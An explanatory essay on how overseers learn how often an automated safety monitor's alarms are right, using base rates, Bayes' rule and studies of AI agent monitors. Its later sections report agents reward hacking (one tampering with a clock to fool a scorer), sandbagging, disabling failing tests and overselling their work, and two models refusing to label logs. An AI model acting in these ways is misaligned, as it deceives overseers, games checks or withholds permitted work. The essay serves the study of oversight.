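# How human overseers learn how often an automated safety monitor's alarms are right

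## What the overseer has to find out

An automated safety monitor watches a process and raises an alarm when it detects signs of a particular danger. A person, the overseer, then decides how to respond. Monitors make mistakes, so part of the overseer's job is to find out how often their alarms are right. An alarm that is right nine times in ten calls for a different response from one that is right one time in twelve, but the two can look identical on a screen.

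Hospitals have used automated alarms for decades. On a ward, a bedside monitor tracks a patient's pulse and blood oxygen and sounds when a reading crosses a limit. The overseer is the nurse, who knows that a loose sensor can produce the same reading as a failing lung. In a company's security operations centre, software scans logins and network traffic for signs of an intrusion, and analysts check the alarms. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) studied what such analysts think of their alarms and found that they complained about how many were false.

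AI developers now have the same problem. OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use, which are AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), a language model reads the sessions after they end, including the agent's internal reasoning. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's rules, and suspicious cases go to human reviewers. By October 2026, the system had several automated layers before the human response (OpenAI, *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026).

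*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. It also warns that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without real power to do so. An overseer who cannot tell how often the alarms are right is close to that position.

### Four counts and four rates

A fictional developer's agents run 100,000 sessions a month. In 100 of those sessions, the agent does something seriously wrong, such as copying out a password it should not have read. The monitor flags 90 of those 100 sessions and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. These figures stay the same from here on, and they fit in a two-by-two table that compares whether the monitor flagged a session with whether the agent did something seriously wrong in it.

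| | Misconduct | No misconduct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Silence | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The bottom row shows the base rate, the share of all monitored cases in which the danger is present. Here it is 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%.

Reading down the columns gives two rates for the monitor. The hit rate is the share of dangerous cases that set off an alarm, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%.

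Reading across the rows gives the two rates an overseer can use. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are true, which here is 90 out of 1,089, or 8.3%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of silent cases that are harmless, which is 98,901 out of 98,911, or 99.99%.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that trigger an alarm, and it is very easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false. Here, a false-positive rate of 1% means that 1% of the 99,900 harmless sessions trigger an alarm, but 91.7% of the 1,089 alarms are false. For only 1% of alarms to be false, there could be only about one false alarm alongside the 90 true ones, which would require a false-positive rate near one in 100,000. People who confuse the two figures are usually overlooking how rare the danger is, a habit psychologists call base-rate neglect. The title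 *99% False Positives* can cause the reverse confusion, because readers may take it to mean a false-positive rate of 99%. It makes more sense as a complaint that about 99% of alarms are false, meaning a PPV of around 1%, since a tool with a 99% false-positive rate would flag nearly everything on the network.

"Reliability" is also ambiguous. Some researchers use it for the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly, whether or not it raises an alarm. Wiczorek and Manzey argue in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* that the PPV matters more to someone deciding whether to believe an alarm. The example supports this. The monitor classifies 98,991 of 100,000 sessions correctly, or 99.0%, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would score higher, at 99.9%. From here on, alarm reliability always means PPV.

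All of these rates depend on what counts as one case. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on step-by-step records of coding agents, some of which go wrong partway through a task. One monitor, built from 847 fixed rules, flagged 86% of the runs that went wrong, but more than three-quarters of its alerts came while the agent was still doing harmless work. An early alert like this counts as a hit if the case is the whole run, because the run did go wrong, but as a false alarm if the case is a single step. In the running example, a case is a whole session.

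### Why the PPV does not come with the monitor

A buyer might hope to find the PPV on the monitor's data sheet. It cannot be there, because it depends on the base rate, and the base rate belongs to the place where the monitor runs. With $b$ for the base rate, $h$ for the hit rate and $f$ for the false-positive rate,

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{b\,h}{b\,h + (1-b)\,f}.$$

The share of alarms that are right is the share of all cases that are true alarms divided by the share that are alarms of any kind, true or false. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of AI agents, uses the same formula under the name "precision at π", where π is the base rate the user expects in deployment.

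Suppose misconduct becomes ten times as common and the monitor stays the same. It now catches 900 of 1,000 bad sessions and flags 990 of 99,000 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are right (the PPV) rises from 8.3% to 47.6%. An overseer who had learned to expect one true alarm in twelve would be badly underestimating the alarms, since nearly half would now be true.

The developer can also change the PPV on purpose. Most monitors compute a suspicion score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the hit rate to 70% and the false-positive rate to 0.1%. At the original base rate, the monitor then raises about 170 alarms, 70 of them true.

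| | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 90 | 999 | 10 | 8.3% | 99.99% |
| Ten times the base rate | 900 | 990 | 100 | 47.6% | 99.90% |
| Stricter threshold | 70 | about 100 | 30 | about 41% | 99.97% |

The stricter setting makes each alarm about five times as likely to be right, but the monitor misses 20 more cases a month. Raising the hit rate would increase the PPV far less. Even if the original monitor caught all 100 bad sessions, the PPV would only reach 9.1%, because there would still be 999 false alarms.

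Wiczorek and Manzey based an experiment on PPV's dependence on the base rate. They simulated a single alarm system, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 40%, in settings where the base rate ranged from 5% to 80%, so its PPV ranged from 10% to 90%. The same dependence matters when reading benchmark results. Felicia and colleagues gave their main test set a base rate of 8.1%, deliberately low compared with the failure rates other benchmarks had reported. The running example's monitor would have a PPV of about 89% on that test set and 99% on their training set, where half the runs go wrong by design. An overseer who applied either figure to a workplace where one session in 1,000 goes wrong would greatly overestimate how often the alarms are right, even if the benchmark had measured the hit rate and the false-positive rate perfectly.

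Designers tend to set alarm thresholds that favor false alarms over misses. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, attribute this to a fail-safe approach and conclude that most decision aids are prone to false alarms as a result. The same trade-off applies to monitors built on language models, though the wording of their instructions can shift the balance. In the tests for *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), monitors told to provide evidence for their suspicions missed noticeably fewer violations of safety rules and permissions, but raised false alarms much more often.

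Anthropic has published error rates for a classifier in daily use. In the "auto mode" of its coding agent, Claude Code, the classifier replaces the person who would otherwise approve each risky command. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. A quick filter blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of a set of real dangerous ones. A slower stage then reasons about the actions the filter blocked. Together, the two stages block 0.4% of harmless actions and miss 17% of the dangerous ones.

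Anthropic gives no PPV, and nobody can calculate one from these rates alone, because it also depends on how common dangerous actions are. With the full system's false-positive rate of 0.4%, about one in six of its blocks would be correct if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, compared with about one in ninety for the quick filter alone. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, about one in fifty of the full system's blocks would be correct.

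### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

An overseer uses a monitor in two ways, and each requires a different number. Compliance is acting when the monitor raises an alarm, and reliance is refraining from acting or checking while it is silent. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). In his analysis, of the two predictive values, compliance should depend only on the PPV (how often an alarm is right) and reliance only on the NPV (how often silence is right). The hit rate and the false-positive rate matter to the overseer only because they affect these two values.

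In the running example, eleven in twelve alarms are wrong, while only about one in 9,900 silent sessions contains misconduct. The second figure makes the monitor look a little better than it is, because 99.9% of sessions would be harmless even without a monitor. Silence lowers the chance of misconduct from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,900. That reduction is worthwhile, but the NPV is high mostly because the agents usually behave well.

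People do not keep the two responses as separate as they should. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, had sixty students look for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers. Before each grid, a red cue warned of a 3 or a green cue indicated none. For half the students, the red cue was right 90% of the time and the green cue either 75% or 95%. For the other half, the rates for the two cues were swapped.

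Changing the red cue affected how students treated the green one, but there was no detectable effect in the other direction. When red was right only 75% of the time, students gave no weight to green, although green was right 90% of the time. It seems that false alarms can make people trust a monitor less when it is silent as well as when it sounds. This goes beyond the familiar cry-wolf effect, in which people respond more slowly or less often to the alarms themselves. The groups had only about fifteen students each, so the results are weak evidence that changing the green cue has no effect on compliance with the red one. Half the grids also contained a 3, a much higher rate than that of real problems on a hospital ward or in a month of agent sessions.

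### What stands in the way of learning the PPV

If compliance should depend on the PPV, and no data sheet can supply it, the overseer has to learn it while using the monitor. The overseer can estimate it by investigating alarms and dividing the number that were true by the number investigated. This is difficult because true cases are few, outcomes come late, the overseer checks only some of the cases, and the verdicts on those can be wrong.

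The running example has plenty of true alarms, at 90 a month. Even so, an overseer who checks 20 random alarms has about an 18% chance of finding no true ones, and might then well conclude that the monitor is useless. Misses are much harder to find. A random check of 1,000 silent sessions would find none of the ten misses about nine times in ten. Real programmes also struggle to find true cases. Anthropic's 17% miss rate is based on just 52 dangerous actions, because each one required Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. Felicia and colleagues had seen agents misbehave in real use, but they generated the runs in their benchmark artificially, partly because real cases were too rare for statistics.

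The overseer may also have to wait months to find out whether an alarm was right. If an agent copies a password in March, an intruder may not use it until June, and until then the session looks like any other false alarm. By then the developer may have released a new agent or moved the threshold, and even a good estimate of the PPV in March would no longer apply.

Overseers also don't check everything. An overseer with time for 200 of the 1,089 alarms learns nothing directly about the other 889, and nothing about the sessions that raised no alarm unless someone opens a few of those too. Learning the truth about only some cases, usually the ones a person chose to act on or check, is called selective feedback. It does little harm if the cases were chosen at random, but overseers naturally pick the alarms that look worst, and the share of true alarms is probably higher among those than among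 all the alarms. Selection affects the published rates too. Anthropic drew its 52 dangerous actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or where someone or something flagged it afterwards. The set could not include a dangerous action that nobody noticed, so the miss rate applies to the kinds of dangerous action that get noticed.

Even after a person checks an alarm, the result is only that person's judgement, and someone else may judge it differently. For *PreAct-Bench*, human annotators rated the conduct of AI agents on a scale from 0 to 5, and their agreement averaged 0.469 on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Felicia and colleagues found higher agreement, 0.82 on a similar coefficient, among annotators with security backgrounds who marked the step at which a run went wrong. However, those runs were cleaner than real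 logs, and the annotators were looking for a violation that the researchers had planted.

When most alarms are false, a reviewer who mistakes even a small share of the false ones for true ones will greatly overestimate the PPV. Suppose a reviewer recognises all 90 true alarms in the example but mistakes 5% of the false ones for misconduct. The reviewer will record 140 true alarms out of 1,089, which gives a PPV of 12.9% instead of the real 8.3%. Checking more alarms in the same way will not correct the error.

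## Making a first estimate before any alarm arrives

An overseer can estimate the PPV before the monitor raises any alarms. The hit rate and false-positive rate come from tests of the monitor, but the base rate has to come from the workplace. The overseer can get it from past incident records, an audit of randomly chosen cases, or a measurement at a similar workplace. The overseer then combines the three numbers using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

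The rule is easiest to use with odds. A base rate of 0.1% means one dangerous session for every 999 harmless ones, or odds of 1 to 999. With $b$, $h$ and $f$ again standing for the base rate, the hit rate and the false-positive rate,

$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}} = \frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{h}{f}.$$

The left side is the odds that an alarm is true, and the first term on the right is the odds of danger before the alarm. The last term, $h/f$, is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the monitor is to flag a dangerous case than a harmless one. In the running example it is 0.90 divided by 0.01, or 90. Multiplying odds of 1 to 999 by 90 gives 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11, which is a PPV of 8.3%. When the monitor stays silent, the ratio is $(1-h)/(1-f)$, here about 0.1, so silence cuts the odds of danger to about a tenth of what they were.

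An overseer who doesn't know the base rate can calculate what it would have to be for half of the alarms to be true. If the likelihood ratio is 90, that base rate is one session with misconduct in every 91. An overseer confident that the agents misbehave less often than that can expect most alarms to be false.

The same calculation works with counts, as in the running example's two-by-two table. The overseer applies the two rates to the bad and harmless sessions in an imagined 100,000, then divides the true alarms by all the alarms. People make fewer mistakes this way.

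### How people misjudge the numbers

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) gave participants short personality sketches and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer. One group read that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other read the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the first group's odds should have been more than five times the second group's, but the groups' average estimates were 55% and 50%.

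One sketch suited an engineer and a lawyer equally well, so each group should have answered with its base rate, 70% for one and 30% for the other. Both groups answered 50%. When participants had no sketch, they used the base rate correctly. An uninformative sketch led people to ignore the base rate, and an uninformative alarm summary could do the same to an overseer.

Doctors and medical students made a similar mistake on a problem much closer to the overseer's. In *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) described a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it with a 5% false-positive rate. They asked 60 staff and students at Harvard Medical School's teaching hospitals how likely someone with a positive result was to have the disease. The answer is about 2%, assuming the test catches every real case, which the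 question did not state. Only 11 gave that answer. The most common answer, from 27, was 95%, and the average was 56%. Those who answered 95% had taken a 5% false-positive rate to mean that 5% of positive results are false.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1980) examines a problem in which a taxi hits someone at night and drives off. In the city, 85% of taxis are blue and 15% are green. A witness says the taxi was green, and tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 80 to 20, or 4, and the prior odds are 15 to 85, so the chance that the taxi was green is 41%. The typical answer was 80%, which is the witness's accuracy with no adjustment for the share of taxis that are green.

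Bar-Hillel argued that people rank information by how relevant it seems and ignore whatever ranks low. A fact about the witness seems more relevant to the accident than a fact about the city's taxis. When the second piece of evidence was also a general statistic, people gave the base rate more weight. An alarm resembles the witness because it is about one session, while the base rate is about all of them.

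Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) argued in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* that percentages cause much of the difficulty. In one of their problems, about breast cancer screening, the base rate was 1%, the hit rate was 80% and the false-positive rate was 9.6%. They also wrote the problem in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from a single population. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of those test positive, while 95 of the 990 without cancer also test positive. The reader only has to see that 8 of the 103 positive results are true. Across 15 problems, participants reasoned correctly 16% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with natural frequencies.

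The counts help because they already contain the base rate. A data sheet that reported "90 of 100 dangerous sessions flagged, 1 of 100 harmless sessions flagged" would also use counts, but two groups of 100 don't show how rare the danger is. Even natural frequencies help only some people. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) pooled the later studies in *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* and found correct answers about 24% of the time with natural frequencies and 4% with percentages.

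Koehler (1996) reviewed the experiments in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* and concluded that psychologists had overstated the neglect, since people rarely ignore base rates altogether. The weight people give base rates depends on the task, and it tends to be greater when they have learned the rates through experience. Even Kahneman and Tversky's two groups differed by five points in the right direction.

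He also questioned the standard for a correct answer. In a textbook problem, there is one base rate and it certainly applies, but in a real decision there may be several, all from slightly different populations. Someone who gives little weight to a doubtful base rate may be reasoning well. This criticism matters a lot for AI monitors, because their overseers often have only a base rate from another company's agents. It is a reason to try several base rates, but it doesn't justify answering 95% to the Harvard question, where the base rate was certain.

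### Why false positives matter most when danger is rare

This problem arose in computer security long before it arose with AI agents. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-positive rate limits an intrusion detector's usefulness more than the hit rate does. He began with the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease, a result that Axelsson said surprised him too.

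He then imagined a modest computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two attacks a day each leave traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million are evidence of an intrusion, a base rate of 0.002%. A detector that catches all 20 and has a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 raises 20 true alarms and about 10 false ones, for a PPV of about 67%. If its hit rate drops to 70%, the PPV falls only to 58%. But if it catches all 20 and its false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, which is still good for many kinds of test, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day and its PPV falls to 2%.

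The odds form shows why, since at least half the alarms are true only if the likelihood ratio is at least as large as the odds against danger. The hit rate cannot exceed 100%, so the false-positive rate can be no higher than about the base rate. Raising the hit rate from 70% to 100% multiplies the odds that an alarm is true by about 1.4, while cutting the false-positive rate tenfold multiplies them by ten. For half of its alarms to be true, the monitor in the running example would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09%, roughly a tenth of its current rate.

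Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results and concluded that at least some kinds of detector were far from meeting it. The exact requirement depends on his assumptions, especially the choice to count log records. If software grouped the records into sessions, there would be far fewer cases to count, and the base rate of attacks would be higher. The general argument holds wherever danger is rare. Erbacher and colleagues later returned to it in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and argued that, because false positives are so numerous, researchers should analyse them as closely as real detections.

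A low false-positive rate is also hard to verify. If a monitor raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless test cases, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In the running example, a rate of 0.3% would mean about 300 false alarms a month, more than three for every true one. Confirming a rate no higher than one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

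### When half the test cases are dangerous

Test sets usually contain a much higher share of dangerous cases than real life does, because a test with only a few would give a poor estimate of the hit rate. A set that is half dangerous can still give sound hit and false-positive rates, since the first is measured only on dangerous cases and the second only on safe ones. But the overseer has to correct the PPV (the share of alarms that are right) for the workplace's base rate.

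People have trouble making this correction even when they have seen how the cases were chosen. In *A Sampling Approach to Biases in Conditional Probability Judgments*, Fiedler, Brinkmann and colleagues (2000) let participants look up individual cases before estimating how often a positive mammogram means breast cancer. Participants who searched by test result gave fairly accurate estimates. Others searched by diagnosis and looked up similar numbers of women with and without cancer, although cancer was rare in the full file. Their estimates were much too high because they trusted the proportions in a sample they had skewed themselves.

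An overseer could repeat the mistake with real sessions. If they open 100 sessions known to contain misconduct and 100 known to be harmless, they will find about 90 alarms in the first group and one in the second, so 90 of the 91 alarms will be true. The overseer has counted correctly, but the real PPV is 8.3%. Using natural frequencies doesn't prevent this error, since the overseer is already working with counts. The sample must also have the same proportion of misconduct as the sessions the monitor checks.

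The overseer can use the odds form to correct the test-set result for the workplace. On a test set that is half dangerous, the prior odds are 1 to 1, so the odds that an alarm is true equal the likelihood ratio, here 90 to 1. Multiplying this ratio by the workplace's prior odds of 1 to 999 gives the odds that an alarm there is true. If the test set has a different mix, the overseer first divides the odds that a test-set alarm is true by the test set's prior odds to get the likelihood ratio.

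A real test of AI monitors shows how much the mix of concerning and harmless runs matters. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, released *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 recorded runs in which AI agents worked on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of these runs, of which 1,676 showed some behaviour of concern and 1,014 were harmless. The main behaviours of concern were reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task by exploiting its rules or scoring, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately performs badly.

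The best monitors, language models with written instructions, caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging at a false-positive rate of 5%. METR chose 5% because its researchers estimated they had time to review about that many false alarms during an evaluation.

The collection has roughly 100 unprompted examples of reward hacking but about 1,500 runs in which researchers told the agent to sandbag. Tested against the 1,014 harmless runs, the reward-hacking monitor would have a PPV of about 64% and the sandbagging monitor about 96%. The sandbagging monitor catches a smaller share of its targets but looks much more trustworthy because the researchers could find or produce more examples of sandbagging. METR warns that how often its labels appear doesn't meaningfully measure how often agents behave this way. At the running example's base rate, both monitors would have a PPV below 2%.

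The hit rates may also be too high. Many of the sandbagging runs are obvious, and METR cautions that the monitors could do worse against agents that hid their intentions better. Some monitors missed even blatant cases. One agent, asked to make a program faster, tampered with the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real running time, and the monitor gave that run a suspicion score of zero. The false-positive rate comes from runs that reviewers had confirmed as harmless, so it leaves out the borderline conduct a monitor would encounter in a workplace. An overseer who starts from these figures should expect a monitor to perform somewhat worse in use.

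In October 2026, Hall and Thompson reran the tests with two of METR's original models and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra (*How reliably can AI audit AI?*). They also tried Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to label the logs. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best monitors now caught nearly all the reward hacking but still only about 80% of the sandbagging.

Improving detection barely raises the PPV. If a monitor with a hit rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 5% watched the running example's 100,000 sessions, it would raise 98 true alarms and 4,995 false ones. Its PPV would be 1.9%, compared with 1.7% for the monitor that caught 87%. METR's researchers could manage the review load during a single evaluation, but at this scale reviewers would face about 5,000 alarms a month.

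In *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, the news site OpenTools summarizes what appears to be the same study but gives a milder ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches, a PPV of 40%. With a 98% hit rate and a 5% false-positive rate, that ratio would require misconduct in about one run in 30, so the 40% figure is only useful to an overseer whose agents misbehave about that often.

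Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested could not feasibly catch nearly every instance of bad behaviour, but could be very useful for estimating how common it is. They reason that an analyst who knows the false-positive rate can subtract the expected false alarms from the total. This works well if misconduct is fairly common. If 10% of runs were bad, the 98% monitor would flag 14.3% of them, far above the 5% it would flag if none were. If one run in 1,000 were bad, it would flag 5.09%, and an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the assumed false-positive rate would be larger than the 0.09-point increase caused by the bad runs. Measuring rare behaviour this way requires a monitor with a much lower false-positive rate.

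### Measuring a base rate in real use

Transluce, a research organisation, attempted such a measurement in August 2026. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) looked for two behaviours in 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own use of coding agents. One was monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission, for example by switching off a failing test. The other was overselling, in which an agent exaggerates what it has achieved.

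A language model judged every session against written rules. A case counted as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. To develop the rules, the Transluce team ran them on 100 random sessions, checked the severe cases and rewrote the rules where the verdicts looked wrong. They also had a second model argue against each severe verdict.

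Severe monitor evasion appeared in 1.9% of the public sessions, and evasion of any degree appeared in 14.7%. Severe overselling appeared in 1.8%, and overselling of any degree appeared in 34.7%. Of Transluce's own 3,671 sessions, at most one contained severe evasion (a rate that rounds to 0.0%), and 0.7% contained evasion of any degree.

If an overseer used these numbers for the monitor in the running example, keeping its hit rate of 90% and false-positive rate of 1%, they would get very different first estimates.

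| Base rate borrowed | Value | Resulting PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Any evasion, public sessions | 14.7% | 94% |
| Severe evasion, public sessions | 1.9% | 64% |
| Any evasion, Transluce's sessions | 0.7% | 39% |
| Running example, for comparison | 0.1% | 8.3% |

The first two rows come from the same sessions and differ only in what counts as misconduct. Even this comparison is oversimplified, because the monitor's own rates would change with the definition. If only severe evasion counts as misconduct, the 12.8% of sessions with milder evasion count as harmless, and a monitor could easily flag many of them. If it flagged half, its PPV for severe evasion would be about 19% instead of 64%. The overseer therefore has to decide what counts as a true alarm before looking for a base rate, and use tests that apply the same definition.

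The difference between the two sets of sessions is harder to explain, but users' working habits probably account for some of it. A session with no review rule gives the agent nothing to evade, and *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* notes that many sessions have none. Almost half of the severe evasion cases (41) came from one user, whose sessions contained detailed rules for code review. Removing those cases but keeping the same number of sessions would lower the severe rate to about 1.1% and the running monitor's PPV from 64% to about 50%.

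That one user also makes the usual margin of error unreliable. Treating the 4,990 sessions as independent gives a range of roughly 1.5% to 2.3% around the 1.9%. But sessions from the same user resemble each other, and a sample without this person would have produced a figure well outside that range. The margin also covers only chance variation within the collection. It doesn't account for differences between SWE-chat and another company's agents, tasks and rules, and the results from Transluce's own sessions suggest that these may differ.

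The judge is itself a monitor, and its mistakes add more uncertainty. A false-positive rate of 1% for severe cases would account for about half of the 1.9%, though the second model's objections were meant to remove such errors. The judge's standard for severity pushes the figure down, because it required strong evidence from the session record alone, and records often don't show how much damage a skipped test did. It isn't clear whether the overcounting or the undercounting is larger.

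A very low measured rate is also uncertain. If one session in 1,000 contained severe evasion, as in the running example, a sample the size of Transluce's would turn up one case or none about 12% of the time. An overseer with only that result could reasonably consider base rates from nearly zero to about 0.15%, which give the example's monitor a PPV from nearly zero to 12%. Even at the top of that range, most alarms would be false, and the overseer can plan the reviewing around that.

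The estimate also goes out of date as new models are released. Most of the public sessions Transluce studied used Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has released several newer models since. In December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If severe evasion became five times rarer than the 1.9% in the public sessions, the running monitor's PPV would fall from 64% to about 26%. An overseer who saw the share of false alarms rise might blame the monitor, when the cause was that the agents had improved.

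## What people learn when every alarm is checked

Suppose the developer in the running example hires enough reviewers to open all 1,089 alarms each month, and they correctly determine within minutes whether each one was true. These are the best possible conditions for the overseer to learn the PPV. Psychologists call information about how each case turned out "outcome feedback", and they have studied how people learn from it since the 1950s.

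Under these conditions, an overseer who keeps a tally will get a good estimate of how often the alarms are right. After 400 alarms, the share of true ones will usually be within three percentage points of 8.3%. An overseer without a tally has only an impression, which each new result changes a little.

### A belief that moves with every result

The simplest account of how such an impression changes is the error-correction rule, also known as the delta rule:

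$$\text{new belief} = \text{old belief} + \text{rate}\times(\text{outcome} - \text{old belief}).$$

The outcome is 1 if the alarm was true and 0 if it was false, so the term in brackets is the error in the old belief. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of that error the person corrects.

Suppose an overseer with a learning rate of 0.1 starts from the correct estimate of 8.3%. If the first alarm is false, the estimate drops by a tenth of 8.3 points, to 7.4%. A true alarm raises it by much more, because the error is much larger. The table shows how the estimates of two such overseers, A and B, change as each sees nine false alarms and one true one, which comes third for A and last for B.

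| Alarm | A's belief | B's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 16.0% (true alarm) | 6.0% |
| 4 | 14.4% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 13.0% | 4.9% |
| 6 | 11.7% | 4.4% |
| 7 | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| 8 | 9.5% | 3.6% |
| 9 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 12.9% (true alarm) |

A tally would give 10% for both, but A ends at 7.7% and B at 12.9% because recent results count for more, which is called a recency effect. The latest result has a weight of 10% in the belief, the one before it 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and a result from 22 alarms back less than 1%.

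Because old results lose weight, the overseer's belief keeps fluctuating however long they work. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a constant PPV of 8.3%, it will typically be about six percentage points off, which makes it as noisy as a tally of the last 19 alarms. A rate of 0.01 would reduce the typical error to about two points, but the overseer would be slower to notice a change. If misconduct became ten times as common and the PPV rose to 47.6%, the belief would on average move halfway to the new value in seven alarms at a rate of 0.1, and in 69 at a rate of 0.01.

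A tally follows the same rule, but its rate keeps shrinking. The hundredth result moves the average by a hundredth of the error, and the thousandth by a thousandth. A tally therefore works very well while the PPV stays the same, but increasingly badly if the PPV changes.

### How closely people's estimates follow the truth

To see whether people learn this way, researchers have to ask them after each result what they believe. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments that did this, with usable data from 240 students. The students classified ships on a simulated display with the help of automated advice. After each ship, they learned whether the advice had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. The advice was right between 30% and 95% of the time, and in most conditions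 that rate changed without warning.

On average, the students' estimates moved towards the true figure but never fully caught up with it. The latest result had a large effect on their estimates. Strickland and colleagues fitted eight models to each student's estimates, and a two-speed version of the error-correction rule did best overall in seven of the eight conditions. In this model, a person keeps two running beliefs, a slow one with an average learning rate of 0.01 to 0.04 and a fast one with a rate of 0.11 to 0.44. The person normally reports the slow belief, but switches to the fast one when the two are far apart, since a large gap suggests something has changed.

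In one condition, the slow rate was 0.03, the fast rate was 0.35 and the switching threshold was 31 points. An overseer in the running example who learned at those rates, starting from 8.3%, would report 11% after one true alarm, 61% after a second in a row, and 13% if the next alarm was false. Two true alarms in a row happen by chance about seven times a month in the example, so this overseer would regularly think the monitor had improved when it hadn't. But the students' advice was right much more often than the example's alarms are, and people may learn at different rates when true alarms are rare.

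People also differed a great deal. For 83% of the students, one of the models clearly fitted best. Among these students, a model that amounts to keeping a tally fitted best for no more than 9% in any condition, and a model with no learning fitted best for between 7% and 47%, depending on the condition. The 47% came from a condition in which students had little to learn, because the advice was 90% reliable, as they had been told, apart from one brief drop to 70%.

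Other experiments have found the same sensitivity to timing. In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006), people drove a simulated farm vehicle with an imperfect collision warning system whose errors came early, late or throughout. The more recent the errors, the lower people rated the system's reliability. In *Human Behavioral Response to Fluctuating Automation Reliability*, one of the sources of the ship data, a period of low reliability had a lasting effect, reducing people's later estimates.

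Recent work with AI advisers also suggests that some people learn from results and others barely do. *Learning to Trust* (2026) gave participants 50 rounds to learn how an AI's stated confidence related to its accuracy. Their calibration improved on average, but some participants didn't learn. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), whether people revised a belief after seeing a result was strongly associated with how far the result was from that belief. It had no clear association with their AI literacy or general tendency to trust automation, so an employer probably couldn't use a questionnaire about either to identify good learners.

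### Learning from the details of an alarm

So far the overseer has had only one number to learn. Real alarms come with details, such as the monitor's suspicion score, the command the agent ran and the files it opened. Some of these make an alarm more likely to be true, and the overseer can learn which.

Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with Egon Brunswik's lens model. In this model, a person can't see the truth directly and has to judge it from cues, which are visible signs imperfectly connected to it. A cue's validity is the strength of that connection, usually expressed as a correlation. In the running example, even the alarm is a weak cue. Its correlation with misconduct is only about 0.27, where 1 would be perfect, because so many alarms are false.

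The model treats the truth and the person's judgement as two weighted sums of the same cues. The judgement is accurate if the person's weights resemble the real ones. In its simplest form,

$$r_a = G \times R_e \times R_s.$$

Here $r_a$ is the correlation between judgement and truth, and $G$ measures how well the person's weights for the cues match the real ones. $R_e$ is how well the cues predict the truth, and $R_s$ is how consistently the person applies the weights. The full equation has another term, for patterns that a weighted sum can't capture. If the details of an alarm predict misconduct with an $R_e$ of 0.5, an overseer with a $G$ of 0.9 and an $R_s$ of 0.8 will reach a correlation of 0.36. Practice can improve the overseer's weights and consistency, but it can't raise the correlation above 0.5 without better cues.

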